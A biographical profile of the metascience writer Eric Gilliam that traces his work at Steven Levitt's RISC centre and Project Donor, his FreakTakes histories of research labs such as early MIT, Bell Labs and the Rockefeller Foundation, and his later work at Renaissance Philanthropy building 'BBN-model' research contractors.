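# Eric Gilliam, author of FreakTakes: a professional biography

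## Education, work with Steven Levitt, and the start of FreakTakes

Eric Gilliam is an American researcher who writes about how successful research organisations of the past worked and now helps people set up new ones. He publishes his work in FreakTakes, a Substack newsletter. On its home page he writes, "I want to help people start historically great labs." He usually writes about organisations such as Bell Labs, early MIT and the Rockefeller Foundation. He worked for Steven Levitt at the University of Chicago, then for the Good Science Project, a think tank on science funding. Since 2025 he has worked at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that builds science programmes for donors and governments.

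Gilliam works in metascience, the study of how people fund, organise and carry out research, usually with the aim of improving it. He specialises in what he calls operational histories, which describe how a research organisation worked day to day, including how it hired, chose problems, and managed and paid for its work. Many of his histories concern ARPA, the research agency that the US defence department set up in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. Its programme managers pay outside groups to pursue ambitious technical goals. On the Foresight Institute's podcast page *What history can teach us about doing better science*, Gilliam asks of the past, "what did we throw away that we shouldn't have"?

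Gilliam is a Stanford graduate, according to two employers, the Good Science Project (2022) in its year-end update and Renaissance Philanthropy in its staff profile *Eric Gilliam*. Neither gives a subject or a year, nor does he in his own accounts of how he came to write. He has called himself a social scientist and has also written that he has "no credentials", presumably meaning no doctorate or academic post in the history he writes about.

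### Levitt's centre at Chicago

Levitt is the University of Chicago economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*. He and Jeffrey Severts founded the university's Center for RISC (Radical Innovation for Social Change), which is unusual for a university center. In *We are an innovation lab for social change*, it describes itself as "not an academic group or research lab". Its staff use data to study a social problem, come up with an unconventional fix, and test it with partners, who may be academics, charities, government agencies or companies. If the fix works, they try to scale it up.

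The Center for RISC's recruiting notice, *Behavioral Social Science Approaches to Social Problems* (2019), describes the centre at roughly the time Gilliam was there. The centre had a team of ten, with backgrounds ranging from anthropology to materials engineering. It was hiring recent graduates in any subject as analysts, at $70,000 a year or more, to do quantitative and qualitative research and run pilots with outside organisations. Gilliam's biographies do not give his job title, but he probably held one of these posts.

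RISC's projects had little in common. Ruby Rorty, an analyst there, listed foster care placements, green infrastructure and school curricula in an episode of a podcast on organ donation, Donor Diaries' *Living Donors*. She also said that Twitter's Community Notes, the crowdsourced corrections that appear under posts, came out of a collaboration between Twitter and RISC's analysts. This account comes from RISC, and Gilliam does not claim to have been involved in the collaboration.

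Gilliam spent "a few years" at the centre. According to his employer, the Good Science Project, he worked on kidney donation, barriers to innovation in life-science research, and inefficiencies in the "innovation pipeline", the route from a discovery to its use. The last two projects sound a good deal like metascience, but the Good Science Project only lists them. It also says he co-taught a data science class with Levitt at the university, but doesn't give the course title or year.

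Gilliam writes in his short Foresight Institute biography, *Eric Gilliam*, that he mostly built up new projects and nonprofits for Levitt, and that Project Donor was the most successful of them.

### Project Donor

Project Donor helps people who have offered to donate a kidney or part of a liver but whom a transplant centre has turned down for a reason they could change. Shuman, Rorty and Levitt report in *Introducing Project Donor* that about one in four of the more than 90,000 Americans on the kidney waiting list in 2022 received a kidney, and that only about a fifth of those kidneys came from living donors. A kidney from a living donor lasts 15 to 20 years, compared with 10 to 15 for one from a dead donor. Yet fewer than 2 per cent of the people who start the process of donating reach surgery.

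Some would-be donors drop out, and some have conditions such as diabetes or cancer that generally rule them out. Others are slightly too heavy, or they smoke. Arougheti (2023) reported in the *Chicago Tribune* article *Many would-be kidney donors are ineligible because of their weight* that most centres want a body mass index (weight relative to height) below 35 and at least 90 days without cigarettes before the operation. At that limit, a six-foot donor can weigh up to 258 pounds, while a five-foot candidate who weighs 180 pounds is slightly too heavy.

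Estimates of how many people these barriers exclude vary. Shuman and Maier estimate 20 per cent of candidates in *Maximizing IOTA Earnings Through Living Donor Eligibility Support*. Project Donor's fundraising page, *Help previously ineligible living organ donors become eligible to donate*, gives the figure as "over 30%" of potential donors. The higher figure may originally have been a share of refusals rather than of candidates, since Rorty told Donor Diaries that weight accounts for about a third of the people the National Kidney Registry rules out at first screening.

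Rorty says the idea came from interviews in which a former RISC analyst asked medical professionals about gaps in access to care and learned that centres were turning eager donors away over weight or smoking, often without telling them they could qualify later. Charities in the field mostly tried to recruit new donors. RISC's economists thought it would be easier to help people who had already volunteered and narrowly failed to qualify.

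Rorty did not name the analyst. The description would fit Gilliam, but it might also fit a colleague. Renaissance Philanthropy, Gilliam's employer, calls him a co-founder of Project Donor, while Arougheti names Levitt as the founder and the project's staff credit the centre. These accounts can all be true, but the term "co-founder" comes from his employer's profile of him.

In practice the programme runs like this:

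1. A transplant centre or donor charity refers someone it has turned down. Some people arrive through social media instead.
2. A case manager, usually a University of Chicago graduate student in social work, talks to the candidate by phone for about ten minutes and then checks in every two or three weeks.
3. The candidate picks from free resources: commercial weight-loss programmes such as Noom or WeightWatchers, an electronic scale, nicotine gum or patches, online therapy. The project also helps with travel costs and with wages lost during recovery.
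4. The candidate goes back to the transplant centre, which applies its own rules and decides.
5. Support carries on for a year after the operation.

One hospital ended its phone screening of Rachel Watson, a digital marketer from Illinois, as soon as she gave her weight. Loyola University Medical Center found that she met every requirement except weight, asked her to lose 17 pounds and referred her to Project Donor. She chose Noom, lost the weight in three months and gave a kidney to a stranger in June 2023. She was back at work four weeks later.

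She was one of eight donors by that December. The total had reached 60 when Shuman and her colleagues wrote their introduction. A market design blog picked it up in February 2025 under the title *Helping potential kidney donors lose weight to qualify*. Shuman and Maier give the fullest count, which covers May 2022 to November 2025. Of 1,330 people who enrolled, 536 were still active and 794 had finished. Among those who had finished, 173 became eligible, after a median of 192 days, and 142 of the 173 donated. Weight was by far the most common problem, and participants lost an average of 6.3 kilograms to qualify.

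About 18 per cent of the people who finished went on to donate, or 11 per cent of everyone who enrolled. Project Donor advertises a rate of 16 per cent and calls it an eightfold improvement on the national 2 per cent. That comparison favours the programme because the national figure includes everyone who makes a first enquiry, even people who lose interest or could never qualify, whereas Project Donor's participants have a fixable problem and are determined enough to work on it for months. Shuman and Maier describe no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 142 would have succeeded without the programme, though Watson's first phone call suggests that some would not have.

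The cost figures also come from the project. Shuman and colleagues calculated that $66 of spending on eligibility resources buys one quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by health), compared with roughly $50 for the charities the evaluator GiveWell rates highest. They counted a year on dialysis as 0.68 of a healthy year and a year with a transplant as 0.84, and added the extra years a transplant patient lives. A later estimate on the fundraising page is about $2,400 per life saved. Austin Chen, who approved the project there for a 2025 grant from the ACX Grants programme, found the figures compelling but said he had not checked them.

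Gilliam had very little direct part in this record. He helped start Project Donor, but other people then ran and expanded it. It launched in May 2022, a month after he took a part-time fellowship at the Good Science Project, and he was already working full-time at the Good Science Project when Project Donor's first donor had surgery in February 2023. He writes that Project Donor "has lived on past my time at UChicago".

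### From reading to writing

Gilliam's hobby during these years was reading about the lives of scientists, inventors and builders who worked between about 1880 and 1965. Because his jobs had always been close to economics, he eventually turned to the literature on the economics of innovation, which uses records such as patents and citations to study where new ideas come from and what speeds them up.

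When Gilliam rewrote the "About" section of FreakTakes in late 2022, he explained that most of the data in the economics research begin around 1970. Some of the findings made sense of what he had read in the biographies, but others showed him that the earlier period had worked very differently from the one the economists were measuring.

Gilliam wrote that someone starting a new science organisation should rely most heavily on the economists' work, while understanding its "extreme limitations". Their data describe science in the later twentieth century, when it had far more money and bureaucracy than before. The new funders he was following wanted laboratories that were "scrappy, moonshot-driven, decentralized, and weird", and he thought the middle of the century was a much richer source of detailed examples. This is a good argument for reading history, though history has its own bias, because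 people write biographies of the inventors who succeeded.

Gilliam gave an earlier account of how he got into the subject in *Speaking as a social scientist…real scientists are the coolest*, the post that announced his newsletter, which he wrote as eric_is_weird. He was doing background research on the Manhattan Project for work and "stumbled into the field" before he knew that it had a name. He said he had been reading everything he could find since 2019, the year Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen published the *Atlantic* article that promoted progress studies, a movement of people who want to know why technology and living standards improve and how to make them improve faster. The two accounts are broadly consistent if the biographies were a hobby and the Manhattan Project research led him to the academic literature. He does not say whether he was already working at RISC.

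### The trial of January 2022

In January 2022 Gilliam decided to find out whether any of this was useful to other people. He would write five pieces and see how things went, he recalled three years later in a FreakTakes post about his move to Renaissance Philanthropy, and he thought the answer worth "a few hundred hours" of his time. (In the late 2022 "About" update it was four ideas on a whiteboard.)

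Gilliam had particular readers in mind, and he names Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe; Tom Kalil, a former White House science official who now leads Renaissance Philanthropy; and Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, an organisation that launches new scientific nonprofits. People like these were founding or funding laboratories and had no time to search the records of old ones. Gilliam had time for this research and was doing it anyway.

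He hoped that someone at a place like the Arc Institute, a new biomedical research institute in California, might enjoy the blog and help him get hired there "just as a budget guy" who picked up research assignments as they arose. In the same post, he writes that he never hoped to become a writer. In his launch announcement, however, he told readers that he would probably quit his day job if enough of them subscribed, to write more and keep developing an unspecified product for the metascience world. The announcement is better evidence of what he wanted in 2022 because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out.

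FreakTakes also has some posts that appear to predate its official start, in a section called "Data Barguments", which Gilliam introduces as "the whimsical part of the Substack that I do for fun". One is about what white people do at weekends, and its chart reached the front page of Reddit. Another covers California's figures for sexually transmitted disease, and a third is about the debate over whether the quarterback Tom Brady is the greatest athlete in any sport. In the Brady post, Gilliam refers to Brady's seventh Super Bowl win as having happened "this last week", which dates the post to shortly after the game on 7 February 2021.

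Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, lists all of these posts below the announcement of the serious newsletter, which means they came earlier. Either the Substack existed by February 2021 or Gilliam wrote the jokes somewhere else and moved them there later. The current wording of the section's introduction must be later, because it mentions the serious newsletter as already running. Gilliam therefore began writing on metascience in January 2022, under the name Engineering Innovation Newsletter, after publishing for fun for about a year.

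Gilliam's first serious posts were about policy. He opened by arguing that America uses both its basic and its applied research grants poorly, and that its research had become less applied and less exploratory since the mid-twentieth century. He followed this with a worked example of what applied research could look like in economics, then a piece on the panels that decide who gets grants. After that he drifted towards history, often through other people's books, and wrote about a new biography of the mathematician John von Neumann, James Watson's account of the discovery of DNA, and German science in the era of the Second World War. Because readers liked the German piece, he stayed with the theme and wrote about the essays of Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science. The next post in Rogue Scholar's listing is the first he published in partnership with the Good Science Project.

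## FreakTakes at the Good Science Project, 2022 to 2024

Stuart Buck, the executive director of the Good Science Project, hired Gilliam as a part-time Fellow in April 2022, the month the think tank officially launched, and took him on full-time later that year. In January 2025, Gilliam wrote in FreakTakes that the newsletter's success was due in no small part to these two "bets".

The Good Science Project is a small nonprofit that tries to improve how the US government funds science. In 2022 Buck and his colleagues concentrated on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. They proposed that the NIH try awarding some grants by lottery, spend 0.1 per cent of its budget on reproducibility, and set up an internal unit to experiment with the agency's methods. The group also sent comments on a draft five-year plan from the NIH's peer-review office,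 but said the published version was almost identical to the draft.

Gilliam wrote for people who wanted to start something of their own, while Buck mostly addressed officials. The think tank also published Gilliam's work, so the fellowship gave him a second audience. By the end of 2022 the think tank's mailing list, which was separate from FreakTakes', had more than 1,400 subscribers, many of them at the NIH, in Congress or at the White House. The undated list of funders on the Good Science Project's *About* page includes Patrick Collison, one of the readers Gilliam had in mind when he started FreakTakes.

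Gilliam worked a day job and wrote at night until he went full-time. He then wrote longer pieces and spent time in working laboratories. Around the same time he started a series of "Shorts", each built on a single quotation or graph, because he estimated that less than 10 per cent of the facts he had collected got into the long pieces.

He describes FreakTakes as "a small applied research shop" for people who start or fund laboratories, and he picks details that the head of a research organisation could use. He doubts that most people want 14,000 words on one grant officer at the Rockefeller Foundation. Early on, several subscribers, mostly from venture capital firms that invest in new science and engineering, asked him to look closely at programmes that already worked well.

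### Early MIT

Gilliam had planned a history of MIT since he started the newsletter. He published it in three parts, beginning in July 2022, as *A Progress Studies History of Early MIT*. He wanted to know what MIT had done differently in its first decades and why it had stopped. He took most of his facts about the university from one book, Philip Alexander's *A Widening Sphere*, and figures on corporate research from economists.

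Early MIT, Gilliam found, combined the workshop training of a trade school with the science an engineer needed to solve unfamiliar problems. An unusually large share of its instructors had day jobs in industry, and the full-time professors consulted for companies to keep up with current practice. Some departments lived almost entirely on industrial contracts. His favourite sort of example is Willis Whitney, an MIT graduate who became the first director of General Electric's research laboratory. Whitney noticed that the factory was throwing away a lot of porcelain rods, asked a foreman about it, found that the furnaces heated unevenly and built a better one. A scientist who never met the foreman would not have known there was a problem. (Gilliam quotes this story from Wikipedia.)

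MIT changed course around 1930. Its governing board included senior men from General Electric and Bell Labs, who expected company laboratories to multiply and to want graduates with a broader scientific education. The board hired the physicist Karl Compton as president to produce such graduates. For several decades the forecast looked excellent. The number of scientists in the chemical industry's laboratories rose from 1,102 in 1921 to 14,066 by the end of the Second World War. Then big companies cut back on research, and MIT did not return to its old methods. Gilliam thinks the board's decision was reasonable and won't call it a mistake, since MIT is probably the best at what it now does.

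Gilliam recommended founding a new school modeled on early MIT. He suggested that a university could set up an institute next door, or a rich donor could start one from scratch. MIT began with about 15 students and five majors, so he thought ten or so instructors, many of them part-time, would be enough.

The weak point is the claim that MIT's teaching caused its graduates' success. Gilliam's evidence is largely a list of distinguished graduates and admirers, including Thomas Edison and George Eastman of Kodak, who pledged $2.5 million the morning after he first met MIT's president. Such a list can't separate the effect of the teaching from the kind of student who chose MIT. Gilliam recognizes this problem when he discusses the du Ponts, who sent seven sons to MIT. Their company opened its research laboratory in 1903, a year after one of the seven became company president. He grants that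 such a family might have built a laboratory anyway, but he doesn't believe the timing was a coincidence. A comparison with the graduates of Rensselaer, an older engineering school that he also considers a success, would be a better test. He cautiously sums up the education as "likely responsible" for what the graduates achieved.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In his most popular early post, "When do ideas get easier to find?", Gilliam argued that a new branch of science produces most of its discoveries in its first years, so funders should try to create new branches instead of developing old ones for decades. Readers liked the argument, but it gave them no practical steps to take. Gilliam and Buck worked on a practical sequel about how a funder could deliberately create a branch. FreakTakes published it in January 2023, at twice the length of any earlier post.

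They chose the case of Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Gilliam read Weaver's autobiography, which was out of print; the few copies he could find cost more than $80. He also compared the division's budgets before and after Weaver arrived.

Before Weaver, the division invited applications in broad areas and funded the best until the money ran out. Weaver thought this spread the money too thinly. He had watched physicists' tools transform chemistry, and he expected them to do the same for biology, where researchers still relied on the optical microscope. For about two decades he put roughly 80 per cent of the budget into this area and used the rest to look for the next one. For the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or never ran. The field had no name until 1938, when Weaver called it molecular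 biology. The Rockefeller Archive Center gives a similar outline and dates the programme from 1933 to 1951.

Between 1954 and 1965, 18 Nobel Prizes went to molecular biology, and the foundation had supported 15 of the winners, on average about 19 years before the prize. Gilliam advises funders to choose a very young field, give it most of the money and leave one trusted person in charge for a long time.

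The Nobel figure is less impressive than it looks. A rich foundation that spends most of a division's budget on one small field for twenty years will probably have supported most of that field's future prizewinners, whether or not its money made the difference. To judge the strategy, we would need to know what happened to other funders who bet nearly everything on one young field. Many of them presumably lost, and failed bets are less likely to be written about at length. Academic historians have also studied the foundation's policy. *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, by Lily Kay, cites several of their studies, including a "Reappraisal" that Pnina Abir-Am published in 1982.

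In *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), Gilliam answered the suggestion that Weaver was just lucky. Weaver went on to fund the crop research that grew into the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poorer countries. He also saw the importance of computing early, and Gilliam credits him with the grant for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence. This record is decent evidence against luck, but it doesn't show which of Weaver's habits mattered. Gilliam admits that he has simplified, adding that Weaver studied the field closely and relied on two excellent scientists, Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, to recruit talented young people. A funder who copied only Weaver's concentrated budget might do very badly.

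He also defends learning from history in general. He argues that turning money into results is too complicated to work out from first principles, so funders should "decide on some heroes, and learn from them".

Gilliam wrote this essay for a competition on how the OpenAI Foundation, the charity attached to the AI company, should spend its money to make AI go well. He wants AI donors to back several modern Weavers, and suggests starting with new scientific fields and better instruments for biology. He does not discuss the dangers of AI.

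### How Bell Labs chose its problems

*How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, Gilliam's April 2023 history of Bell Labs, is the best example of his method because he can say exactly what people did. Bell Labs was the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and its staff invented the transistor. Gilliam asks how they came to work on problems useful to a telephone company, when the laboratory's admirers often picture brilliant people following their curiosity. He drew on oral histories, Jon Gertner's book about the laboratory and a speech by Mervin Kelly, who managed it for many years.

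He found that managers steered the basic researchers in three ways:

1. They gave researchers what Gilliam calls a "long leash" within a "narrow fence". A new researcher could spend time looking around before settling on a project, but the project had to have some obvious bearing on the telephone business.
2. They kept researchers in regular contact with the engineers and factory staff who might use their work. A researcher could not refuse a colleague's request for help.
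3. They employed systems engineers, about a tenth of the staff, who knew both the research and the telephone network and whose job was to find the problems most worth solving.

A systems engineer might notice that the company was spending a lot on repairing wires in certain climates and take the problem to the metallurgists. One Bell executive often pointed out that a new plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more money than the laboratory's research budget for that decade.

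Gilliam's longest example is the mobile phone. In 1947 two Bell engineers proposed dividing the country into hexagonal cells, each with its own small antennas, so that distant cells could reuse the same radio frequencies. Almost twenty years later, two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, began to work out whether such a network could be built. They had to determine how big a cell should be, how to split one as customers multiplied, and how to pass a call between antennas while the caller was driving. A third systems engineer, Joel Engel, joined them about a year later. The three answered enough of these questions for the company to risk serious money on development, and other engineers then spent months driving around with recording equipment to test the signals.

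Gilliam also addresses the obvious counterexample, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon was famous for riding a unicycle down the corridors, but most such stories date from after his great discovery. He described his freedom at the laboratory as "something of a special favor".

Gilliam advises that a new applied laboratory should have at least one systems engineer for every ten or so basic researchers. Bell had about one for every researcher, but Gilliam reasons that a young laboratory is simpler and needs fewer. The one-in-ten ratio is his own judgement rather than a finding. A bigger difference is that Bell's systems engineers were looking for improvements in a national telephone network, where even a small one could save millions, and a new laboratory has no comparable system to search.

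A month later he applied the same approach to a company that was still operating. In a guest essay for Welch and Schneider's *OpenAI* (2023), an issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter, he predicted that OpenAI or its rival DeepMind would make the next big advance in AI even if the current kind of model stopped improving. His analogy was a jiu-jitsu gym that stayed on top after its rivals had learned to defend against its leg locks, because it had a good system for developing new techniques. He listed what would have to be true for him to be wrong, including that ChatGPT had been a fluke. But he gave the credit to OpenAI's processes, "whatever they are", and so inferred a good organisation from a good result, which the Bell Labs piece mostly avoids.

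His next large series was on ARPA, and FreakTakes collects it under the heading "ARPA Playbook". It includes histories of ARPA's contractors, which led to his October 2024 essay on building more organisations like them.

### Advice for Answer.AI

Gilliam had wanted to advise laboratories directly since at least late 2022. The Good Science Project reported that year that he had begun work "on the ground" with MIT's Office of Innovation and with Arcadia Science, a young biology research company in California. At about the same time, he told readers that he would spend a week interviewing and observing at a well-known new science organisation, with more visits to follow. He did not name the organisation, which was probably Arcadia, and the next eight posts in Rogue Scholar's listing are about other subjects.

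The fullest example of his advice is a piece he wrote in January 2024 for Answer.AI, an AI laboratory. Jeremy Howard, a former president of the data science company Kaggle, and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, had announced the laboratory a month earlier with $10 million. They planned to keep it very small and look for practical uses of existing AI models. Howard admired Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park and asked Gilliam for a "totally honest assessment" of the plans.

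In *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, Gilliam (2024) told the founders to learn from both Edison and the General Electric laboratory, which opened a generation later and worked quite differently.

Gilliam treated Edison as the model for pursuing a single enormous project. Edison set out to light lower Manhattan, which required a bulb, a generator, underground wiring and a power station, most of which did not exist. He and his assistants rejected more than 6,000 plant specimens in their search for a filament. They also dug up the yard at Menlo Park to build a one-third-scale model of the district's wiring, and dug it up again after two weeks of rain ruined the first version. Edison considered manufacturing and cost from the start, but he treated them as limits on what he could build and did not try to maximise profit. Gilliam recommended this combination of ambition and practicality.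 He also warned that Menlo Park depended almost entirely on Edison's own ideas and would probably have stopped making progress without him.

General Electric's laboratory ran many smaller projects at once, all meant to improve the company's products. Gilliam wanted Answer.AI to copy how the lab used Irving Langmuir, a scientist with little interest in light bulbs. On Langmuir's first day, Whitney told him to walk around and ask the applied staff about their work. He could then study anything he liked, for as long as he needed, as long as it related to a problem one of them had.

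Langmuir chose to study the black film that formed inside bulbs. After testing one gas after another, he found that the film came from the hot tungsten filament evaporating onto the glass, not from air left by an imperfect vacuum, as everyone had thought. Nitrogen cut the evaporation a hundredfold but wasted electricity, so he made the filament thicker and coiled it to keep in the heat. The new bulb lasted three times as long as any other. The work took three years, and his curiosity about how tungsten vapour condensed led to a Nobel Prize. Gilliam likes the arrangement because it gives the scientist time and freedom while ensuring that the laboratory can use the answer if he finds one.

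Edison's model suits a technology that needs a whole new system around it, while General Electric's suits a product that exists but works badly. Gilliam thought Answer.AI could follow both models by putting one team on a big system while the others explored. He also urged the founders to hire a systems engineer, ideally full-time.

Gilliam also included a failure, the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, which partly answers the complaint that he studies only winners. The company had brilliant staff, and DARPA was pleased with its work, but its private investors needed it to make money and it signed an unreasonably expensive lease. Gilliam concluded that a laboratory should take money only from people who share its goals. Answer.AI's founders had already kept enough voting shares to stop investors overruling them.

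Gilliam blames the disappearance of the old laboratories on the recession of the 1970s and the short-term management fashions of the 1980s, not on any scientific failing. Universities could not easily take over the model. In 1927 Compton proposed building departments around one or two outstanding people who would control hiring and equipment, but he couldn't make it happen even as president of MIT. Gilliam saw an opening for a new company, which would have no old habits to undo.

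Answer.AI republished the piece on its website. In an introductory note, Howard called Gilliam the "foremost scholar and historian" of research laboratories of the last two centuries and said he found the insights "utterly compelling". He did not say which of them he would act on. The piece contains little criticism of the plan, and much of it supports what Howard already believed about Edison and small teams. In his introduction on the Good Science Project site, Gilliam had written that he would count it as a win if the founders used "even one nugget" to run things slightly differently.

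### Readers and influence

FreakTakes grew by word of mouth. In late 2022, when it was less than a year old, Gilliam had written almost twenty pieces and had about 200 Twitter followers. He still got an email for each new subscriber because he enjoyed the notifications. By May 2026, he estimated that his FreakTakes work totaled about 200,000 words. None of these updates gives a subscriber count. His most popular posts from October 2024 to January 2026 got around 50 likes each. He made his first podcast appearance only in May 2025, which he announced in FreakTakes' *My Appearance on the Foresight Institute Podcast*.

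Gilliam wrote in January 2025 that the blog's influence had grown steadily among "the small number of key individuals" he writes for. He said his pieces help some of them decide how to structure their organisations, but gave no examples of such a decision.

Other people's accounts show that readers admired and used Gilliam's ideas. Corin Wagen, an MIT graduate, wrote in *Elegy for the MIT of Yesteryear* (2022) that the series had left him "transfixed, and saddened", and he later co-wrote a FreakTakes post with Gilliam. The magazine *Works in Progress* published Gilliam's history of Edison in 2023. In the book *Inside the Box*, the journalist David Epstein credits him with the phrase "long leash, narrow fence", according to an extract in Isegoria's *For every person who needs more freedom, there are ten people* (2026). None of these accounts describes a laboratory that changed how it works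 because of Gilliam's writing. The blog most clearly influenced decisions to hire Gilliam. Buck hired him twice, and Renaissance Philanthropy hired him in January 2025 to put his ideas into practice.

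## Renaissance Philanthropy and the effort to build new research contractors

Gilliam's current job grew out of an essay, *A Scrappy Complement to FROs*, which he published in FreakTakes in October 2024 and then on the Good Science Project's website. Science funders were increasingly copying ARPA, mostly its use of programme managers. After writing several histories of ARPA projects, Gilliam thought these funders had missed that many of the best projects succeeded because ARPA could hire exceptional contractors.

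Gilliam calls this kind of contractor a BBN-model organisation, or BBN, after Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the ARPAnet, which was the forerunner of the internet. A BBN pursues an ambitious technical goal and pays for the work with a mix of contracts and research grants. It prefers projects that push technology a long way forward, builds things people will use, and mixes researchers and engineers more freely than a university department does. It can be a company or a nonprofit.

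Gilliam presents the BBN as a complement to the focused research organisation (FRO), a time-limited nonprofit that donors fund up front to build one scientific tool, dataset or method. Adam Marblestone and his colleagues set out that model in *Nature* in 2022, and Convergent Research had started six FROs by the time Gilliam wrote. An FRO often costs $20 million to $100 million, and few would-be founders raise that much. Gilliam thought many BBNs could start with about a tenth of the money. For example, an FRO suits neuroscientists who need one complex new chip, while a BBN can serve those who need many simpler chips by making them one contract at a time.

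The drawback of a BBN is continuing risk, because it has to keep winning work, whereas an FRO has its money from the first day. Gilliam advises anyone who can raise the money for an FRO to start one instead.

### The hospital contract

Two MIT professors founded Bolt, Beranek and Newman in the 1940s to take on acoustics work that was too big for their own laboratories. In the late 1950s the firm hired J.C.R. Licklider, who gave up a tenured post at MIT to lead its move into computing. He wanted people to work with computers interactively, when most users handed in a job and waited for the results. The firm bought him a $30,000 machine and then a $150,000 one, and he and one of the founders went to Washington to look for contracts that would use it.

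One of the most useful contracts came from the NIH, after a partner at the firm persuaded the director of the NIH's Clinical Center that hospitals would one day do their administration by computer. The firm agreed to develop a system that many hospital staff could use at once, and received about $10 million in today's money over three years. Massachusetts General Hospital eventually used the system. The engineers had to install terminals, reduce the machines' error rate, train doctors and provide customer service.

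Licklider's group had no great interest in hospital administration, but the system had to respond to its users immediately, so the contract paid for years of research on real-time computing. That research was too speculative for industry and involved too much engineering for a university. By the time ARPA wanted a computer network in the late 1960s, the firm had spent years on similar problems. It won the contract and delivered the first four nodes within a year, on time and on budget.

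It worked because the hospital needed roughly what Licklider wanted to build. Gilliam acknowledges that many good technical ideas have no such customer, and he describes other ways a BBN could fail. It might never raise its starting grant, or it might win some early contracts and close a year later when they run out. It might also take money from funders who don't share its goal and become "a myopic R&D contractor". He gives Battelle and Raytheon as examples of what a BBN should not turn into. The last danger is probably the hardest to guard against, because a firm that drifts away from its goal can look healthy for years.

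Gilliam's other main example, the Carnegie Mellon University group that built early self-driving vehicles for DARPA, was also a success. He does not estimate how many contractors started with similar ambitions but became ordinary firms. In a January 2026 FreakTakes post, he explains why the model became rare. Universities such as MIT gave up the contract work that had trained founders, agencies became slower to buy from small firms, and talented graduate students went to venture-backed startups. He thinks new customers such as AI laboratories, hedge funds and rich philanthropies are now as flexible as early ARPA was. If he is right, the model can come back, though the new contractors may drift into routine work if many earlier contractors like BBN did.

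### A new job and fewer histories

On 10 January 2025 Gilliam announced on FreakTakes that he was joining Renaissance Philanthropy full-time, while keeping a fellowship at the Good Science Project. His biggest task would be to help other people start and expand BBNs. He would look for researchers with a technical vision that universities and startups could not accommodate, and for funders with projects that no existing contractor could do well. He had already helped to start one organisation, Project Donor.

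He expected to write about a third as many long histories (pieces of more than 7,000 words). He planned to write more Shorts and to publish interviews, proposals for new BBNs and notes from funders. He called the decision "bittersweet" and hoped to be a full-time researcher again at some point.

The forecast proved optimistic. Gilliam's list of posts shows no new long history between the announcement and the end of January 2026. The last one, about a wartime blood laboratory at Harvard, had come out five days before the announcement. He published a guest essay on how to fund BBNs and interviews with Brendan Fong of the Topos Institute, a mathematics and computer science nonprofit; Ilan Gur, then the head of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); and Jano Costard of the German innovation agency SPRIN-D. Then he published nothing from 18 July 2025 until 16 January 2026, when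 he promised a guest post every Friday for two months. By April the FreakTakes home page showed two, one on crop genetics and one on machines that could make almost anything.

### The FRC Launchpad

ARIA is a public funder inspired by ARPA. In October 2024, three months before Gilliam changed jobs, it named Renaissance Philanthropy one of its first Activation Partners (*Meet our Activation Partners*, 2024). These organisations help ARIA's researchers turn their work into something people can use. ARIA received almost 200 applications and chose nine (Shah, *One year of Activation Partners*, 2026).

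Gilliam's part of the partnership is the FRC Launchpad. FRC stands for frontier research contractor, which is Renaissance Philanthropy's name for a BBN in its UK programme. Renaissance Philanthropy's *UK Horizons* page sets out the terms:

- The programme aims to take four UK teams a year, either new or already running, and gives each up to £100,000 over 12 months.
- A team must work on a problem in one of ARIA's chosen research areas and spend at least 51 per cent of the money in the UK.
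- Each founder has a weekly working session with Gilliam and joins a weekly group session. Founders also get introductions to possible customers.
- The curriculum covers how to win contracts, the basics of law and accounting, and case studies from history.

The first founders met in London in the week of 13 October 2025, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Insights* page dates the public announcement of the cohort to 1 December. Renaissance Philanthropy named five organisations, one more than its yearly target:

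- **Cultivarium**, under Henry Lee, studies and engineers unusual organisms for biotechnology.
- **The Living Physics Lab**, under David Jordan, wants to make biological experiments as reliable as computing.
- **Basis**, under Zenna Tavares, is building software that reasons about probability and cause and effect.
- **The Topos Institute**, under Brendan Fong and Tim Hosgood, uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to help experts from different fields combine their models.
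- **Syntato**, under Karen Sarkisyan, works on crop genetics and compares its work to designing and making computer chips, "but for plants".

Gilliam writes that ARIA sets aside £400,000 a year for the programme. That covers only four grants of the maximum size, so the five teams cannot all have received that much unless the budget grew.

At least two of the five were already established. Cultivarium was an FRO that Lee was considering turning into a BBN, so one model can also follow the other. Topos already had grants and contracts from DARPA, ARIA and others when Gilliam interviewed Fong for FreakTakes in February 2025. One of its contracts was for ARIA's programme on making AI systems safe to use in places such as the power grid. The Launchpad is helping Topos to grow.

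In the interview, Fong also said Topos could take on deep technical risks that a startup would avoid, and could maintain software for years, which academics have little incentive to do. Gilliam agreed, but pointed out that Topos has "an arbitrary constraint" of its own, because it can only work on what DARPA, ARIA or some other open-minded funder will pay for. A BBN doesn't have to satisfy investors who want a billion-dollar market, but it depends on the interests of a few public agencies.

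It is too early to judge the Launchpad by results. In February 2026, four months after the first cohort began, Shah, a product manager at ARIA, listed it among the programmes that were spreading beyond the UK. His evidence was a sentence in Gilliam's newsletter saying that agencies in other countries had been in touch about similar programmes. He had figures for some other partners, including Fifty Years, which trains scientists to start companies and had helped to produce 26 companies in 15 months.

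### How much ARIA money went to BBNs

Gilliam's best evidence of demand for BBNs is a tally he published in FreakTakes on 16 January 2026. Using ARIA's figures for its most recent financial year, he added up the awards to the few organisations he considers BBNs and ranked them as if they were a single university. Together they had won more than the University of Cambridge and all but one of the other UK universities.

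A large part of the total came from Amodo Design, an engineering consultancy in Sheffield, which alone was about level with the University of Oxford. The other BBNs together still exceeded the University of Edinburgh, so the result does not depend entirely on Amodo. Syntato was too new to appear in the data.

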